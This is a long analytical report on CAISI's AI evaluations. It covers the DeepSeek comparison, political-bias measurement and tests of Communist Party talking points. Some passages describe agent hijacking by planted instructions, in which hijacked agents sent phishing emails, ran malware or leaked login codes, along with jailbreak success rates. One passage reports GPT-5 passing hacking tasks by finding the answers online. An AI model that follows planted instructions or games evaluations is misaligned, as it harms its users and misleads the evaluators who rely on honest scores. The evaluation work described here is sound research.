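The public descriptions of the agreement do not support that suspicion. The agreement concerns USAi, GSA's platform for offering AI models to federal employees. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop methods to evaluate "performance, security, and functionality" in employees' everyday work. GSA added in its announcement that CAISI would supply tools, help it "select and interpret benchmarks" and assist with hands-on testing. The agencies also plan guidelines and checklists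 that other departments can use.

Neither announcement mentions political neutrality, the order on "woke AI" or OMB's guidance. Both present the work as part of the Action Plan, and NIST ties it to the plan's technical assignment to help agencies run their own evaluations. On this evidence, CAISI's role is to teach agencies how to test the AI they buy, leaving them to decide what to test for.

The separation may not hold in practice. A press release does not list everything an agreement permits, and help with selecting benchmarks could extend to benchmarks for bias. Suppose GSA asked CAISI whether a set of 300 political questions was statistically sound. CAISI could properly check whether the sample was large enough and whether graders agreed, without endorsing anyone's definition of "ideological". But GSA could then tell a vendor that its model had failed a test developed with CAISI's help,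 and the verdict would carry some of CAISI's scientific authority. Publishing the benchmark and CAISI's advice on it would let outsiders see which part of the judgement was CAISI's.

### No published test of American models

CAISI has published no test of American models for partisan bias. The updates NIST lists up to December 2026 instead cover Chinese models, joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute, statistics, incident response and how AI might increase a person's ability to do harm. CAISI has tested whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, but a model could do well on that test and still favour either side in American politics.

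The gap fits CAISI's instructions, and CAISI also has a practical reason to avoid the subject. If it publicly called a company partisan, that company might stop volunteering its unreleased models for tests of cyberattack and biological weapons risks, which most people would consider more important.

If the administration wanted an official scientific finding against "woke" American companies, it had a testing unit under its authority and sixteen months to get one, but it has not published any. This is weak evidence against the idea that CAISI's superiors use it for every political purpose they have. However, the only political slant CAISI has publicly measured is towards the Chinese Communist Party, which helps make slant look like a Chinese problem.

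The absence of a published test does not show that CAISI never ran one. CAISI keeps much of its work with developers confidential, and it might not publish a study that embarrassed an American company or contradicted the president. The absence also does not show whether American models are neutral.

### Why partisan slant is hard to measure

Someone has to write the answer key for a test of neutrality, whereas a test of coding ability already has one. Three choices can change a model's neutrality score even if the model stays the same.

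Models tend to go along with the way a user frames a subject, so the wording of test questions affects the results. A model may sound like a Democrat when asked whether the government should do more to prevent gun deaths, and like a Republican when asked whether the government should protect the right to own a gun. A test made up mostly of one kind of question will find a slant that the tester introduced. Paired prompts, which Vought mentioned, reduce this problem by making the same request from both sides, but someone still has to decide whether the two versions are equally loaded.

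A neutral answer could be one that gives equal space to both parties' arguments, takes a position halfway between them, or declines to take sides. Any of these is defensible on a question of values, such as whether abortion should be legal, but all of them can be wrong on a question of fact. If one party denied that vaccines prevent measles, a model that took the halfway position would pass a crude test of neutrality but violate the order's requirement that models be truthful. The law firm Baker Botts saw a similar tension in GSA's first draft, and added that the line between ideological content and a legitimate safety measure is subjective.

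Refusals are the least obvious difficulty in measuring political slant. A model might decline to answer 60 of 100 political questions, then lean left in 24 of its answers and right in the other 16. If the tester leaves out the refusals, the answers split 60 to 40 per cent, a gap of 20 points. If the tester counts refusals as neutral, the left-leaning and right-leaning answers make up 24 and 16 per cent of the total, a gap of 8 points. But if 45 of the refusals were to requests for a conservative argument, the refusals are the strongest sign of slant, and neither figure reflects that.

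Researchers have found ways to work with these difficulties. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let the public decide what counted as neutral. They put 30 political prompts to 24 models and collected some 180,000 judgements from about 10,000 Americans who compared the answers. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant.

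This is decent evidence that the administration's complaint has some basis. Agreement across party lines makes the complaint harder to dismiss as Republican grievance. But the result measures perception, and the researchers cautioned that perceived slant is only one criterion policymakers might use. The order forbids intentional slant, and the result doesn't show whether any developer intended it.

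Developers have built their own tests. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults, including expressing personal political opinions, covering only one side and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors, and that bias appeared mostly in response to emotionally charged prompts.

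In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts that made matching requests from opposite political sides. A version of Claude then graded whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 95, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

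Anthropic's test measures whether a model helps both sides equally, so a model can score well and still look slanted to the public if its answer to a single question is unbalanced. Both companies also had an interest in the outcome, and each chose which faults its test would count. A government laboratory with no product to sell could test for bias more credibly, provided its superiors did not choose the faults either. Anthropic released its prompts and grading method, so CAISI could run the test on American and Chinese models, have people of different political views check a sample of the grades, and publish the results so that outsiders could repeat the test.

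## The DeepSeek report of September 2025

On 30 September, ten weeks after the White House published the AI Action Plan, CAISI took up its assignment on Chinese models with a 69-page report on DeepSeek. The Chinese developer had startled the technology industry in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that performed well and, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, had cost little to train. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described the report as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models.

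Lutnick announced the report with the words "American AI dominates". CAISI's measurements are mostly credible, but they support a narrower claim. In the summer of 2025, the best American models were far ahead of DeepSeek's on cyberattack tasks, clearly ahead in programming and barely ahead on some knowledge tests. They were also much harder to misuse.

### What CAISI tested

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) with four American ones, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model at the time, and GPT-5-mini was a smaller, cheaper version of it. Of these four, only gpt-oss is open-weight, as DeepSeek's models are.

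Both companies were already working with CAISI. OpenAI published an update on its collaboration, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), eighteen days before the DeepSeek report. These relationships may explain why CAISI chose the two companies, since it already knew their models, but they also mean that CAISI was comparing its partners' products with a competitor's. MeriTalk noted that CAISI had left out xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. CAISI also left out Google's and Meta's models. The report's figures for "U.S. models" therefore cover only two companies, and adding a weaker American model might have narrowed some of the gaps.

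CAISI tested the models on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* listed many of them, including SWE-bench Verified for software engineering, MMLU-Pro and GPQA for knowledge, three mathematics contests, and AgentDojo for security. CAISI also used private benchmarks it had built with universities and other federal agencies. It wrote a test of whether models repeat Communist Party narratives, and DeepSeek's models did so more often than the American ones.

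Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them locally. The results therefore describe the models without any filters that DeepSeek adds in its own app.

### Capability and cost

NIST announced that the best American model had beaten V3.1 "across almost every benchmark". The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". That percentage is relative to the number of tasks V3.1 solved. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software, Opus 4 solved 66.7 per cent of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8 per cent. The difference is 12 percentage points, or 22 per cent of V3.1's score.

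On two cyber benchmarks, the best American model solved over 80 per cent more tasks than V3.1. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gave the range in the full report as 20 to 80 per cent. NIST's announcement used the bottom of that range, although the top would have made DeepSeek look weaker.

The gaps in science and mathematics were smaller. Even the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls on China, read the report as putting DeepSeek "nearly at parity" in those subjects. FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) also stressed how quickly DeepSeek had improved. On SWE-bench Verified, the older R1 solved 25.4 per cent of the tasks, less than half V3.1's score.

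CAISI found that GPT-5-mini, an American model, performed similarly to V3.1 across the 13 performance benchmarks and was 35 per cent cheaper on average. DeepSeek's list prices per token (a word or piece of a word) were low, but CAISI compared the cost of finishing the tasks, including retries and the use of tools. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many attempts. Ticong reported that V3.1 also took longer to respond (1.7 seconds, against 1.2 for the leading American models) and had to make extra passes because it could handle less text at once.

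The announcement's claim that DeepSeek lagged in adoption is harder to understand, because the announcement also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25 per cent more than the American open-weight model, its closest American equivalent, received in its first month. DeepSeek could still be far behind OpenAI in total use.

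### Hijacking and jailbreaking

An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as an email account or a web browser. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's. CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details.

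A twelvefold difference could mean 12 per cent against 1 or 60 per cent against 5, but the rates for particular attacks suggest that the problem was serious. R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for American models, according to Ticong. Daily Security Review reported that V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model wrote none.

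CAISI's twelvefold figure compares R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, with the American "frontier models" GPT-5 and Opus 4. Using R1-0528 favoured DeepSeek, but leaving out the open-weight gpt-oss favoured the American companies. CAISI wrote that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the DeepSeek models in resisting hijacking, which is a much weaker result. For an organisation choosing between open-weight models, the difference in security may therefore be far smaller than twelvefold. When NIST later restated the finding, it again compared DeepSeek with "leading U.S. models".

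Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. gpt-oss, which is also an open model, did much better than DeepSeek, so openness alone does not explain the gap. Because the technique is well known, American developers may have trained their models to resist it, and a less familiar one might have produced a smaller gap. But weakness to a well-known technique is a bigger problem in practice than a weakness only an expert could find, because anyone can look the technique up.

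Tests by other researchers partly support CAISI's findings on hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to hijack agents, with V3.1 among the targets. Sustained attacks succeeded against even the more robust models, and robustness depended more on a developer's training methods than on a model's general ability. CAISI's results are consistent with this, since V3.1 was close to the American models in mathematics but easy to hijack.

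The American advantage may not extend to every kind of hijacking or to newer models. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested a different kind of attack, which succeeded in 89.6 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.5 and 84.1 per cent against DeepSeek V4 Pro. It concluded that the weakness was common to agents rather than specific to one model. These results don't contradict the 2025 figures, because both the attack and the models had changed, but they are a reason not to treat "12 times" as a lasting difference between Chinese and American AI.

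### Several headlines from one table

In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a report on another Chinese model, reprinted the scores from eight of the performance benchmarks. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, and the last row gives their simple means.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber: exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
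| Cybench | Cyber: hacking contest tasks | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge, in several languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics contest | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
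| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics contest | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |
| Average | | 81.3 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 68.2 |

The results support very different headlines, depending on the benchmark chosen. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, GPT-5 scored 73.5 and V3.1 scored 40.0. That means GPT-5 solved about 29 tasks and V3.1 solved 16, a difference too large to put down to luck. A press officer who wanted to show that America is far ahead could accurately write "American model solves 84 per cent more hacking tasks". On MMLU-Pro, the best American model led by only 90.2 to 89.0, so a press officer at DeepSeek could just as accurately write "Chinese model within two points of America's best".

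The choice of reference model matters just as much. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, by 13 points on average. Opus 4 led by less than 5 points on average, and V3.1 beat it on three benchmarks, including one mathematics contest by nearly 11 points. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, an open American model, on six of the eight. Reporting that last result as the headline would have been as accurate as Lutnick's headline, and arguably more useful to someone who needs a model they can download.

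The result also depends on which tests are included. Without the two cyber benchmarks, V3.1 averages 78.2 and Opus 4 averages 78.1. An official could have turned an American lead into a tie by excluding those benchmarks on the grounds that most office workers don't need hacking skills.

CAISI's choice to compare the best models from each side is defensible, because it shows which country has the most capable models. A comparison with gpt-oss alone is harder to defend, since gpt-oss is much smaller than V3.1 and cheaper to run. All three American models also beat V3.1 on both cyber benchmarks, so its weakness there doesn't depend on which one it is compared with. However, Opus 4's lead on Cybench is only about three tasks, which could easily be chance.

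The claim that DeepSeek trails far behind in general does depend on which model it is compared with. It is true against GPT-5 in some subjects, doubtful against Opus 4 and false against gpt-oss.

### Lutnick's announcement

The second paragraph of NIST's announcement is a statement by Lutnick. He called the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI", wrote that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

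In the report itself, CAISI, the secretary's own agency, declined to assert the general superiority that he was claiming in public. It wrote that including models did not imply endorsement, "nor does it assert their superiority over any other model", whether on a specific task or in general. It described the results as preliminary and its measurements as "known to have methodological limitations". NIST routinely adds a disclaimer about endorsement when it names commercial products, and any competent laboratory admits the limits of its tests, so these caveats are not evidence of a protest by the staff.

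Lutnick's conclusion about "foreign AI" goes further beyond the evidence than his remark about dominance. CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, and none from DeepSeek's Chinese competitors or from countries such as France and Canada. On X, he was somewhat more precise, writing that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering", which the scores support.

The announcement also simplified other findings. One heading read that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the finding below it compared one American model with one DeepSeek model. The announcement mentioned that the performance gap was largest in cyber and software tasks, but not how small it was elsewhere. It did give the main figures and the rise in downloads, and FDD's analyst found the near parity in science and mathematics by reading beyond the headlines.

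Some journalists made the findings sound even stronger. Tom's Hardware wrote that American models had outperformed DeepSeek in all the tests, but NIST had written "almost every benchmark". MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek's models cost 35 per cent more. In fact, GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less than V3.1, which means that V3.1 cost 54 per cent more than that one model. These were the journalists' mistakes, but they would have been less likely if NIST's announcement had included more about the limits of the results.

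Soon after the report came out, Darin LaHood, a Republican representative from Illinois, told Axios he hoped it would win bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, compared the Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids", a reference to the telecoms company that Washington has treated as a security threat.

### The update of 20 November

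NIST marked its web page "Updated November 20, 2025" without explaining what changed. The trade magazine Quality Digest had reprinted the announcement on 29 October, three weeks before the update, as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). All the figures, the headings of the key findings and the wording of Lutnick's statement are the same in both versions.

Only two differences could be more than punctuation or house style. The magazine has "the Trump administration's" Action Plan where NIST's page has "President Donald Trump's". The magazine also refers to "malign influence" from "foreign AI systems", while NIST's page has "malign foreign influence" from "adversaries' AI systems", the phrase Lutnick had used in June. The magazine's editors may have made both changes. If NIST made them, it brought the page closer to the secretary's language, but no finding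 depends on either phrase.

NIST could have revised the full report without changing the announcement, but the published scores show no sign of a revision. On 2 October Ticong reported that V3.1 scored 40 per cent on Cybench, against 74 for GPT-5, and 55 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, against 63 to 67 for the American models. Those figures match the ones CAISI reprinted in December. The update was most likely minor, but NIST could have explained it in one sentence on the page.

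### Objections to the report

Eric Hartford, a developer of open models that he deliberately leaves uncensored, wrote the most detailed attack on the report. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called it "a political hit piece disguised as science". His tone is overheated and he makes some mistakes, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

Tom's Hardware objected that CAISI tested outdated models. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in the same week as the report. But no laboratory can test a model before it has access to it, and V3.1 was recent, having come out in August, the same month as GPT-5. CAISI did include the original R1 from January, but none of the headline comparisons on capability, cost or security relied on it.

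The objection is stronger against how people later used the results. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a later set of safety tests, found that jailbreaks succeeded in 9.6 per cent of cases against DeepSeek V3.2 but 45.3 per cent against V3.2-Speciale, another version of the same model. These tests differ from CAISI's, so the results don't show that DeepSeek cut its failure rate from 94 per cent to 10. But the gap between the two versions is a reason not to treat any one figure as representative of DeepSeek's models, let alone of Chinese AI.

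Hartford also complained that CAISI had used "secret benchmarks" that outsiders could not reproduce. Testers have a good reason to keep some questions private, because developers may otherwise train their models on the answers. The largest gaps in the table above also come from benchmarks that outsiders can run, so the secrecy does not affect them. But readers have to take the private results on trust, which is harder because the administration that supervised the tests wanted American companies to win. CAISI could reduce the problem by letting an independent laboratory repeat the private tests under a confidentiality agreement.

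Hartford was wrong to write that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since one of the four American models was gpt-oss, but he was right that Llama and Mistral, two other well-known families of open-weight models, were missing. CAISI's results for gpt-oss count against his explanation that open models in general have fewer safeguards. But one model is limited evidence, and Hartford described gpt-oss as "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though he gave no figures.

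According to Daily Security Review, CAISI chose GPT-5-mini for the cost comparison because its performance was close to V3.1's, and acknowledged that the comparison had limits. This is a sensible way to compare prices, because a buyer who would be content with V3.1 wants to know the cheapest way to get similar work done. Hartford's complaint that CAISI gave no method for its cost figures therefore seems mistaken.

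CAISI did not show that any single American model was both much better and much cheaper than DeepSeek, though its headlines give that impression of "American AI" when read together. The large lead in capability belongs to GPT-5 and Opus 4, while the saving of 35 per cent belongs to GPT-5-mini. The method did not guarantee a result in favour of American models. In a later report, NIST found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its American comparator on five of seven benchmarks.

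Hartford's main objection is that NIST deliberately blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app and running the model locally, by counting downloads while warning about national security. The app sends users' messages to servers in China, which he accepts is a real concern. If people download the weights and run them on their own computers, nothing goes to DeepSeek. Stanford University's AI research and policy institute, Stanford HAI, also cites control over one's own data as an attraction of open-weight models.

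CAISI's security findings don't depend on data going to China, though. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an email is a danger to its user wherever it runs, and CAISI found this weakness by running the weights itself. The stolen login details in its simulations would have gone to the attacker, not to DeepSeek. Hartford's stronger point is that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spying. CAISI's tests don't show that DeepSeek's models were working for the Chinese government, but Lutnick's phrase "adversary AI" could easily give readers that impression.

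Users reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 through their developers' services, which may add safeguards, whereas CAISI tested DeepSeek's weights without any such protection. A company that hosts DeepSeek itself could add its own filters and get safer results than CAISI did. It could also remove the safeguards, and NIST later cautioned in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that users can circumvent them when they host an open-weight model themselves. The 35 per cent figure also means little for a company that runs V3.1 on its own hardware, because its costs depend on its machines and electricity, not on DeepSeek's list prices.

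### Where political influence is visible

The announcement shows the administration's choice of question by presenting the report as a response to Trump's Action Plan. In the plan, the administration told CAISI to study the politics of Chinese models and to publish "as appropriate", but NIST left out that qualification when it described the assignment. Much of the rest of the report follows Lutnick's statement of June 2025, in which he asked about capabilities, adoption and security. Neither document mentions cost, which the staff or a superior might have added to the report, for instance because DeepSeek's low prices were a large part of its appeal.

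The report's presentation is the other clear sign of influence. Lutnick endorsed a conclusion that was not in the report, and NIST published it above the findings.

The design is harder to judge. A superior could have suggested GPT-5-mini for the cost comparison, or asked CAISI to leave gpt-oss out of the twelvefold figure, but there is no evidence that anyone did. The hijacking test, unlike the private benchmarks, has a public history, which shows that it did not originate in the Trump administration's trade policy. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, developed the test, AgentDojo, and the AI Safety Institute adapted it before becoming CAISI. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the record of the adapted code, dates from February 2025 at the latest. According to a NIST blog post, the institute first tried the test on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

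The evidence suggests that CAISI did not alter its results, though it could have in principle. In tests during 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. This agrees with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek was well behind in that field, although UK AISI used different tasks and so did not replicate the result. Lutnick had also told CAISI in his June statement to look for backdoors, and CAISI did not report any. If CAISI had been willing to invent findings, a backdoor would have been far more useful to the administration than a lower score on a programming test.

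CAISI's staff also published a flaw in results that favored an American model, which staff under orders to protect America's lead would have had good reason to keep quiet about. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, examines how models pass tests in ways the designers did not intend. On Cybench, NIST identified three instances of GPT-5 solving a task by finding the answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. This makes little difference to the comparison with V3.1. Even if all three instances had occurred in a single run of the 40 tasks, they would account for only 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead.

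There is less evidence about the release. Publication helped supporters of the bill against DeepSeek, but there is no sign that anyone chose the date to help them. CAISI also included V3.1 within weeks of when the model came out, which left little time for a long political delay. The secretary was glad to announce the findings, so their prompt publication does not show whether he would have allowed CAISI to publish a report in which DeepSeek did better.

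## Testing whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions

The DeepSeek report also contains CAISI's first results from its assignment on Communist Party talking points. According to NIST, DeepSeek's models "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American reference models. As with partisan slant, someone has to decide which answers count as inaccurate or misleading, so political influence could affect this finding more easily than a coding score. Researchers outside the US government have nonetheless found the same tendency, often with larger numbers, so it is unlikely that anyone invented the result. It is more doubtful whether "four times" is a fair summary and whether CAISI was right to look for only one government's narratives.

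### From question to score

American officials were already asking Chinese models such questions before the White House published the Action Plan. In July 2025 Reuters described a government memo on the work in a story that The Standard published as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. State and Commerce Department officials were asking the models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English. They scored whether a model engaged with each question and, if so, how closely its answer followed Beijing's line. They had found Chinese models significantly more likely than American ones to follow it. A State Department official said the government might eventually publish the results to warn about bias in Chinese AI.

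No public evidence shows that these lists became CAISI's test, but the approach is similar and CAISI belongs to one of the two departments. Some officials therefore expected a particular result and had a use for it before CAISI published anything.

CAISI used 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. The models answered in their own words. Later tests at Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, suggest this was a sensible choice. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that forcing models to answer yes or no changed the results, sometimes substantially, and that the models then reasoned more about what the tester expected. CAISI described its questions as "politically sensitive", according to Axios, so the scores apply to contentious subjects and not to everything people ask about China.

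NIST did not explain in its announcement how CAISI chose the questions. Political scientists Pan and Xu explained how they chose theirs in a peer-reviewed study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They took 145 questions from three records: events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Readers may object to those sources but can see that Pan and Xu did not pick questions by trying them on DeepSeek first.

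In December 2025 NIST defined a model's "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of party talking points that the model agrees with when it answers a question. It also referred to "narrative flags", presumably the claims that a grader looks for in each answer. Suppose a question about the 2019 Hong Kong protests has four flags, one of which is that foreign governments organised the protests. A model that repeats only this claim scores 25 per cent on the question. CAISI then averages the scores for all the questions.

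NIST refers readers to the full DeepSeek report for the method. Its two web summaries do not identify who wrote the talking points, who judged them inaccurate or misleading, or whether people or a model graded the answers. A superior could most easily influence these decisions, so they should be reported alongside the headline figure. Grading is also difficult because a long answer can contain both a correct description of Chinese policy, such as "China claims Taiwan as its territory", and a disputed claim about history, such as "Taiwan has always been part of China".

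NIST's wording also leaves it unclear whether the flags include true statements that the party likes to repeat, such as that poverty in China has fallen sharply. In September it wrote about "inaccurate and misleading" narratives, but its December definition mentions only talking points. If true statements are flagged, an accurate answer can raise a model's score. Pan and Xu avoided much of this problem by checking whether answers included specific facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested.

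Refusals can distort the score in the other direction, as they can in a test of partisan slant. If the tester counts each refusal as agreeing with nothing, a model that refused every question would score zero. NIST's label of "more censored" for higher scores would then be wrong, because the most heavily censored model would get the lowest score.

BaiChuan, a Chinese model from 2023, refused to answer 60 per cent of the questions Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, the highest rate of any model they tested. Yet only about 8 per cent of its responses were completely inaccurate, no more than for the American models. A test that counted only false statements would have missed most of its censorship. Ozerov let readers choose whether to count refusals as neutral, count them as fully pro-China or exclude them from the score. CAISI could publish its results in the same three ways.

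### Four times as many, or nine points more

Ticong reported the percentages behind CAISI's headline. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points 5 per cent of the time in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American reference models. The ratios and gaps in the table come from these figures.

| Language of the question | DeepSeek V3.1 | American models | Ratio | Gap |
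|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 2–3% | 1.7 to 2.5 times | 2 to 3 points |
| Chinese | 12% | 2–3% | 4 to 6 times | 9 to 10 points |

NIST's figure of "four times as many" therefore fits V3.1 in Chinese if the American rate was 3 per cent. NIST may instead have combined both languages and all three DeepSeek models, including R1-0528, which CAISI found the most censored. An American using V3.1 in English would have seen about twice as many misleading talking points as with an American model, though the American model's rate was low.

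The ratio and the gap are both accurate, but they leave different impressions. "Four times as many" makes V3.1 sound full of propaganda, while "nine more talking points in every hundred" sounds like a moderate problem. It is also true that V3.1 avoided 88 per cent of party talking points even in Chinese. Ratios are also unstable when the smaller number is close to zero. If the American rate had been 1.5 per cent instead of 3, V3.1's rate in Chinese would have been eight times as high with the same answers, while the gap would have grown by only 1.5 percentage points.

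The English result may also be due to chance. If each of the 190 questions had one talking point, V3.1 would have agreed with about ten of them in English and the American models with four to six, a difference that could easily be luck. In Chinese, V3.1 would have agreed with about 23 and the American models with four to six, which is too large a difference to dismiss. Several talking points per question would make the test more precise, though errors in answers about the same event tend to occur together.

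The ratio is useful for judging whether DeepSeek treats these subjects differently from its American competitors, while someone deciding whether to use the model needs the percentages. A rate of 12 per cent is a serious fault for a news agency that summarises Chinese politics but hardly matters to a firm that processes invoices. NIST put only the ratio in its announcement, which was accurate but made the result sound worse than the percentages would have.

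### The enlarged test of December 2025

CAISI used the measure again for its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. NIST described its censorship as minimal in Spanish and Arabic, two languages the DeepSeek announcement had not mentioned. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking was about as bad as R1-0528. GPT-5 was the only American model in the comparison.

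NIST warned that the new scores, such as Kimi's 26 per cent, were "not directly comparable" with the old ones, such as V3.1's 12 per cent, because CAISI had enlarged both the set of questions and the list of narrative flags. If the added questions concerned subjects on which the party line is especially strict, every Chinese model would score higher without having changed. R1 and R1-0528 appear in both reports, so CAISI could have shown the effect of the changes by printing their old and new scores together.

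The December report is some evidence that nobody dictated the findings. The administration's case against Chinese models would have been stronger without the low figures for English, Spanish and Arabic, which are spoken by most of the people it hopes to warn. CAISI called the model "relatively uncensored" in those languages and listed this among its key findings. But readers have few chances to follow this measure over time, because the benchmarks NIST named in its 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 all test capability.

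### What outside researchers found

Some of the best support for CAISI's result comes from an analysis published three months earlier by the China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese journalism and propaganda. It used data from SpeechMap.ai, a non-profit that had put 50 sensitive questions to Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish. An AI model sorted the responses into complete answers, evasions and refusals. In Chinese, DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52 per cent of the questions in December 2024. The original R1 gave complete answers to 30 per cent in January 2025, and R1-0528 to 2 per cent, or one question.

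R1-0528 mostly answered with ready-made passages in the style of party statements. Asked about Tibet, for example, it replied that the region is "an inalienable part of China". Earlier versions had been subtler and left out awkward facts. CAISI later called the same model the most censored it had tested, although it used different questions and scoring.

R1-0528 failed to give a complete answer in Chinese 98 per cent of the time, but its alignment score was only about 26 per cent. Both can be true because an evasive answer may contain only one of several talking points, or none. A percentage for "censorship" therefore means little unless the report citing it names the measure.

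Pan and Xu provide the most careful comparison with American models. They put each question to nine models in 100 separate conversations, using two sets of models, from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent of the questions, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's rate was two to four times that of the American models, which is close to the ratio CAISI found, though CAISI found lower rates for both.

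Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, and others left out the main fact. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A weaker model might invent facts on any subject, so Pan and Xu compared refusals on the full set with refusals on 30 less sensitive questions. The gap between Chinese and American models was considerably smaller on the less sensitive questions, which suggests that politics explains more of the gap than a general lack of ability does.

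Other tests have found similar problems. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17 to 41 per cent of the answers balanced, as Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reported. Both figures suggest a much larger problem than CAISI's do, but NewsGuard used claims it already knew to be false state propaganda, and Aleph Alpha counted refusals and changes of subject against a model. Aleph Alpha also sells AI, so it stands to gain from doubts about Chinese competitors.

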